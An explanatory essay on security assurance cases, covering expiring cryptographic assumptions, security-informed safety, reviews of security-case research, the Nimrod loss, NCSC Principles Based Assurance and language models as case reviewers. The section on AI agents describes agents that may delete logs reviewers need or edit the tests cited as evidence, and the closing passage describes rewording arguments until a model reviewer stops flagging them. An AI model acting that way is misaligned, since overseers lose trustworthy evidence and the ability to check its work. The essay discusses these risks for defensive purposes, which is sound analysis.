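A device might install any software update signed with its manufacturer's 1024-bit RSA key. Its security case would assume that no attacker can factor a 1024-bit number. This was once a reasonable assumption. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* reported the factoring of RSA-768, a 768-bit challenge number, when 1024-bit keys were in wide use. The team that factored it thought a 1024-bit number would be about 1,000 times harder to factor.

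In September 2026 the public record for factoring RSA numbers rose twice in 16 days. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the two prime factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which he had found with the AI model Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis used idle graphics processors (GPUs). According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on them, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running the whole time.

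A standard formula gives a rough idea of what this means for the device. With the best published method for ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a large number N grows approximately as

> exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this estimate, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. That is 900 GPU-years at the efficiency of the September run, or about a month on 10,000 GPUs. The actual amount of work could be quite a bit higher, because the formula leaves out memory limits and a late stage of the calculation that is hard to spread across machines. Still, a manufacturer can no longer assume that the attack is out of reach for a government or a large company.

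Two months later, the attack became cheaper again. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, cut the cost of forging 1024-bit signatures and found a cheaper way to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. The website *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896.

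The device itself didn't change during this time. Goodenough and colleagues advise developers to maintain a security case after deployment, "especially whenever the system is modified", but a team that waited for a modification would have missed the problem. The problem was also foreseeable. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, notes that the web abandoned 1024-bit RSA more than a decade ago. He also reports that in March 1999 the Netscape browser included a 512-bit key that it trusted for authenticating websites. Researchers factored a different 512-bit number later that year, but Netscape didn't remove the key until 2002.

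A writer can reduce such delays by attaching a trigger to the assumption. For example, the manufacturer could commit to replacing its keys once anyone publicly factors a number within 256 bits of their length. That rule would have required replacing 1024-bit keys when RSA-768 was factored. The case then also needs claims that someone will watch for the trigger and that the device can accept a new key.

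Safety assumptions expire too, as steel corrodes or more trains use a line. But corrosion usually advances at a rate that inspectors can measure, and it doesn't reach every bridge on the same day. A published attack can simultaneously affect every device that uses the same key length. An attacker can also save an encrypted file now and read it when the key becomes breakable. The assumption in a case about medical records may therefore need to hold for a patient's lifetime, even if the hospital replaces the software in five years.

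### Systems that AI agents change

Dykstra argues that an assurance case normally assumes a fairly stable system, a fairly stable body of evidence and a change process that people manage. AI agents weaken all three assumptions because they can change code, settings and tools faster than people can revise an argument. They also select, summarise and produce evidence about the systems they change.

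Suppose an agent finds a vulnerability, patches it, and reports that the patch passes all the tests the agent wrote. Those tests may check only the attack route the agent thought of, and an attacker can use a similar one. A security agent that can change both firewall rules and logging may remove the records that reviewers need to judge its decision.

Dykstra's main remedy is to separate the agent that acts from the mechanism that checks it. The tests could come from an older suite that the agent can't edit, or an independently run tool could try to refute the claim that the patch works. A second AI model with the same instructions, tools and data would be a poor check because it may well make the same mistakes. The formal proofs in the previous section fit this remedy well because a separate proof checker accepts or rejects an AI-written proof without relying on the model's output about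 whether it is correct.

Dykstra also proposes measuring "invalidation latency", which is how long an organisation takes to recognise that earlier evidence no longer applies. An auditor could update a library or change an agent's permissions, then time how long the organisation takes to flag the affected claims in the case. This seems a practical test, but he offers a framework and worked scenarios, with no measurements yet. Part of the problem is older than AI agents, because many online services already changed too often for anyone to rewrite an argument by hand after every release. The bigger change is that an agent may edit the tests that the case cites as evidence.

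### What a frank case gives away

A good security case records remaining risks, untested conditions and unresolved doubts. An attacker who obtains it learns which places are promising to attack first and which defences the owner trusts least. Defeaters, which are doubts about the argument, make this worse because the unresolved ones are the most useful to an attacker.

Cryptographers have long addressed part of this concern by designing systems to remain secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. A claim that would fail once outsiders read the argument for it was probably weak already. But this approach doesn't cover known flaws that the owner hasn't yet fixed, or the details of how guards and monitoring staff work. Dykstra accepts that full disclosure may be unsafe, and proposes giving each person the information their role requires.

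An evaluator could read the whole case in confidence while customers received a shortened version. This protects the sensitive parts, but customers then have to trust the evaluator, because they can't tell whether a missing branch is secret or was never written. Secrecy also leaves fewer outsiders to find mistakes before an attacker does. Owners probably gain most by hiding specific unfixed weaknesses for a limited time and publishing as much of the rest of the argument as they can.

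### Adding attacks to safety cases

Many systems need both kinds of argument, since someone who takes over the software of a train or an insulin pump can injure people. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in a paper subtitled "If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe", examine how security would affect an existing safety case. Their approach, which they call security-informed safety, covers matters that a conventional safety case may leave out, such as tampering by a supplier, deliberate attacks after deployment and controls that weaken as attackers become more capable.

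For the chemical tank, the safety case may argue that the relief valve and the shutdown system fail independently because they have different designs and power supplies. But if engineers maintain both through the same company network, one stolen password may be enough to disable both. In a security-informed case, engineers would have to challenge the claim of independence. A separate security report might never connect the password to the one-in-a-million figure, and making that connection is the main advantage of the security-informed approach. Because an attack can undermine the safety claims themselves, adding a single "security" branch to a finished safety case is unlikely to be enough.

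Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly also describe practical differences between the fields, including less mature development processes in security. A team that doesn't keep test records, or can't say which version it tested, has little evidence to support an argument. Weinstock and Lipson suggest that regulators and certifiers could treat a process as inadequate for high-assurance systems if it fails to produce the required evidence, which would give developers a reason to improve it.

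The pace of change will probably be harder to overcome. A safety engineer has good reason to leave a well-tested system alone, because each modification can introduce a fault and may require a new review. Once attackers know about a vulnerability, the same system may need a patch within days. Developers can prepare by separating the parts most likely to need patches from the safety-critical ones, and by arguing in advance that changes to the former can't affect the latter. Where they can't separate them, somebody has to decide whether to run the system with a known vulnerability or with a patch that nobody has fully reviewed.

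## What trials, reviews and official schemes show

### A case written after the fact

The York report describes a trial in which Scott Ankrum retrospectively wrote an assurance case for a US National Security Agency project whose developers had worked to EAL 5, the fifth of the Common Criteria's seven levels. In *Structured Assurance Cases*, Ankrum and Kromholz (2005) also recast the Common Criteria and two safety standards as arguments.

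Ankrum found three gaps in the project. One threat had no matching requirement. Elsewhere, the project had requirements, but nobody had shown that they were enough. Some requirements also depended on others that the project didn't meet. In the Common Criteria, for example, a requirement to log events depends on one for a reliable clock, because an investigator can't reconstruct a break-in from records with the wrong times.

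The second gap is the easiest to miss without an argument. Suppose a developer keeps a table that pairs each threat with the requirement meant to counter it. For the theft of passwords in transit, the table lists encryption of the login page. The row looks complete even if the page for changing a password sends the new one unencrypted. A developer who has to state and support the claim that this requirement is enough to counter the threat is more likely to think of the other page.

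This one trial shows that developers can follow a demanding standard and still leave gaps that someone finds by writing a case, but not how often this happens. The trial had no comparison group, so a careful newcomer who spent the same time on the same documents might have found the gaps without writing a case. Because Ankrum wrote his case after development, the trial also provides little evidence on whether a case written during development would pay for itself through fewer late repairs, as the SEI hopes.

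Graydon and Kelly partly explain how such gaps survive. They wrote out the Common Criteria's requirements and objectives as a GSN argument, with the top claim that a product correctly implements sufficient countermeasures. Graydon then looked for weak steps and noted 173 problems. He discarded 52 that came from mistakes in capturing the argument. Sixty of the remaining 121 concerned missing or inadequate evidence.

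For example, developers must explain why they chose their assurance requirements, but under the evaluators' handbook, any explanation is acceptable unless it obviously contradicts the rest of the document. From level 3 upwards, tests must cover every subsystem, but nobody has to measure how much of the code the tests run. At the higher levels, developers must supply source code from which the product could be built, but they don't have to provide complete evidence that they built it from that code.

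Graydon did this in only several weeks, with no particular expertise in software security, on a standard that had already gone through several rounds of review. This is encouraging, but the earlier reviewers may have known about some of the 121 problems and accepted them. Graydon and Kelly don't claim that all the problems are new, and concede that they can't prove the problems are interesting. Their test of feasibility was also easy to pass, because they would have called the method infeasible only if more than 90% of the problems had come from capture mistakes.

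### Fifty-one papers and no failures

In January 2019, Mohamad and colleagues searched three research databases for work across the whole field and narrowed the 8,440 results to 44 papers. They found another seven by following up references. The 51 papers contain 26 approaches to building a security case or part of one. Sixteen of these approaches cover both the argument and the evidence, but five of the sixteen give no example of evidence.

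Thirty-six papers include some kind of validation. Twenty-one use illustrations, in which researchers applied their idea to an example in a research setting. Eleven use case studies, three use experiments and one uses an observation made as part of a design project. Mohamad and colleagues reserve "case study" for work in an industrial context but apply the label loosely. One of the 11 uses a power sliding door example from a car-safety standard, and another examines security standards.

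None of the three experiments shows whether a security case would help a government evaluator find more flaws, though their topics are useful to study. One dealt with finding documents that could serve as evidence, one with using security cases to teach information security, and one with checking whether a web application met a certain grade of service.

Third parties did the validation in only five of the 36 papers, and the authors judged their own work in the other 31. Ankrum and Kromholz, for instance, wrote the example case themselves and then assessed it.

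None of the 51 papers argues against security cases or reports a failed validation. Mohamad and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. If teams publish only when security cases help them, a reader will find no failures, however often the method fails. Mohamad and colleagues also looked at reports outside the usual journals and conferences to reduce this problem, and found no failures there either.

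Another, simpler reason is probably that an illustration can hardly fail. A researcher who invents a way of structuring an argument and applies it to an example they chose will nearly always produce an argument. The test could fail only if the researcher predicted something that might not happen, such as reviewers finding more flaws.

The later evaluation of CASCADE recorded only specialists' opinions. A direct test would plant known flaws in a product and give two groups of reviewers the same evidence, with a structured argument for only one group. If the argument took 200 hours to write, a fair comparison would give the other group 200 extra hours of testing or code review. A case could easily help reviewers find more flaws than a disorganised folder of reports would, but still fewer than a month of additional testing would find.

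### The Nimrod objection

A case could also do harm if people trust it more than they should. In September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the case should have revealed the danger of fuel leaking near a very hot pipe. The people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a box-ticking exercise.

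A company could write a security case the same way, by starting from the conclusion that its product is secure, collecting whatever documents it has and arranging them in a diagram. The result might look more convincing than a checklist because it has the form of an argument.

The York report responds that competent evaluators must audit the evidence. In the laptop-encryption example, an auditor would ask for the records behind the box that reads "forensic examination of ten test disks", check that the disks ran the version of the software on sale, and perhaps re-examine one disk. An auditor can't repeat everything, but the argument helps them choose what to check by showing which evidence the top claim depends on most.

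This is a good reply, but it makes the value of a case depend on people who would be valuable even without one. An outside reviewer is not enough either. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had approved the work without checking it properly. A regulator that requires security cases without paying for competent auditors may therefore add paperwork without improving security.

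### The cybersecurity case for road vehicles

Standards bodies have adopted security cases anyway. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), the automotive standard behind CASCADE's headlamp example, requires a "cybersecurity case" for the vehicle systems it covers. In the papers that Mohamad and colleagues reviewed, the most common specific reason for using security cases was compliance with standards and regulation (eight papers). Six more papers cited the method's record in safety. Much of the interest therefore came from rules and from experience in safety, with little direct evidence from security.

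Mohamad and colleagues also complain that many papers mention compliance without identifying the rule that calls for a case. ISO/SAE 21434 explicitly calls for one. Most of the evidence comes from documents the standard already requires engineers to produce, such as threat analyses and test reports, which limits the extra work. But a manufacturer can easily file those documents under suitable headings and write very little to connect them. Whether such a case is accepted depends on the assessor, as it did with the Nimrod.

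### Principles Based Assurance in Britain

CESG, which York had advised to experiment with assurance cases, became part of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2016. The NCSC now has a method called Principles Based Assurance, which uses the CAE notation. In *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* (December 2022), Duncan A, the NCSC's technical director for assurance, traces the choice of this method to a 2021 NCSC white paper.

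Duncan A explains that the NCSC's existing security principles weren't precise enough for assessors to build a repeatable case from them. NCSC staff therefore break each principle into claims that a vendor can support with evidence, and publish the reasoning as diagrams called claims trees. The NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) does this for products that connect to the internet or another public network. Its 18 principles fall under five themes: development, the build environment, deployment and maintenance, communication with customers, and the features of the particular product.

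Here are three of the principles, each with one of its claims and the kind of risk that a tester might report if the vendor couldn't support it:

| Principle | One of its claims | Possible risk if the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the composition of the software | The vendor has identified and documented all third-party components | The vendor may not realise that a newly published vulnerability affects its product |
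| Distribute software securely to customers | Customers can verify the integrity of the software and its updates | A customer may install an update that an attacker has altered |
| Enable the logging and monitoring of security events | The product protects the integrity of its logs | An intruder may erase the traces of a break-in |

The tester reports these risks to customers without a pass or fail verdict, and customers decide what to do about them. A customer with its own monitoring system might accept poor logging in a product that another customer would have to reject. This is an advantage over a certificate, which records the same result for both.

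The method still differs considerably from the security cases that York had in mind, because the NCSC has written most of the argument in advance, much like a security case pattern, and the vendor mainly supplies evidence. Fixed claims make reports easier to compare, but they share the main weakness of checklists. The secure design principle, for example, has five claims, including that the product has no default passwords, checks its input and stores credentials securely. A vendor can support all five even if the product has a design flaw that none of them covers. To address this, Duncan A says that each product should have its own claims document, which refines the published claims, and that vendors of new kinds of product can propose different ones. How closely the method resembles a real security case will depend on how often vendors and testers adapt the claims in these ways.

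The scope is also narrow. NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)* page describes the testing as an assessment against a "commodity threat", which roughly means attackers who use widely available tools. The testers don't assess how well a product performs its intended function, even if that function is security. A firewall could get an excellent report for protecting itself but be poor at blocking hostile traffic. Buyers who know only that a security product has been through government-backed testing could easily assume otherwise.

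Vendors can assess themselves or go to one of the independent Cyber Resilience Test Facilities. techUK's *NCSC announce new measures to boost confidence in cyber resilience* (2025) reported the plan for these facilities in May 2025. In July, NCC Group (2025) announced that it was one of three accredited laboratories at launch. Infinum's *We Became One of Only Four NCSC-Certified Cyber Resilience Test Facilities* gives the number as four. GRC Solutions says it completed the first evaluation, for a large manufacturer of security products. On 29 January 2026, NCSC's *One small step for Cyber Resilience Test Facilities* (2026) confirmed that the first products had received their reports.

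Duncan A had expected the NCSC to certify that independently checked reports followed the proper process. The NCSC seems to have dropped this idea, since BSI's *Inside the NCSC's Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT)* says the service has no certificates, no minimum level and no requirement for buyers to use it. Since buyers don't have to use it, vendors will take part only if customers ask for the reports and read them.

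So far, the scheme has shown that laboratories can carry out these assessments and that some vendors will pay for them, but not that the assessed products are more secure. Becrypt, whose operating system has been through the process, quotes its chief executive as saying that the method does a lot to avoid tick-box compliance. He has worked in the field for thirty years and has seen many such schemes, but he also has a product to sell. Comparing the number of vulnerabilities later found in assessed and unassessed products would provide better evidence, though the comparison could mislead because vendors who volunteer for testing are probably more careful than average already.

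The vendor's choice of laboratory creates another problem. RISCS, a British research institute for the human side of cyber security, warns in *Assurance by Principle* (2024) that vendors could game the system by seeking several evaluations. Suppose each laboratory has a 30% chance of overlooking a certain weakness, independently of the others. A vendor that pays three laboratories then has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one report that omits the weakness, and can show customers only that report. RISCS recommends that every new evaluation refer to earlier ones of the same product, which it suggests will probably need a central register of reports. It also asks the NCSC to watch for opportunistic behaviour during the early rollout and suggests studying a sample of reports. Such a study could compare what different laboratories find in the same product, which would be more informative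 than counting their reports.

### Language models as reviewers

Competent reviewers are scarce, and cases can be very long. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who first have to find the argument in all this material may end up commenting on its presentation rather than its reasoning. Yu and colleagues tested whether large language models could do some of the reviewing.

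Yu and colleagues collected established criteria for reviewing assurance cases and wrote them as formal rules, along with the problems a reviewer might find under each and possible fixes. They used the rules to write prompts for four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), which then reviewed GSN cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and classified what the models did well and badly.

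DeepSeek-R1 came first and GPT-4.1 second. Most of the models did relatively well, but they sometimes made things up or gave comments too generic to help improve the case. Yu and colleagues conclude that language models can assist human reviewers but can't yet replace them. All four models are now well behind the best available, so a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

The study covers assurance cases in general, so its implications for security cases are less clear. A coherent, informative review can still miss the one flaw that an attacker would use. A more relevant experiment would leave a gap in a security case, such as not addressing a thief who finds the passphrase in the laptop bag, and measure how often each model detects the gap and how often it flags sound arguments as flawed.

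Better models would not solve the problem that York's reply to the Nimrod objection was meant to address. A model that reads only the case can't tell whether anyone examined the ten disks. A person, or an AI agent with access to the disks and the test records, has to check. The vendor also writes the case, so if it can run the same model privately, it can reword a weak argument until the model no longer flags it, just as an attacker can alter a malicious file until it gets past a filter.
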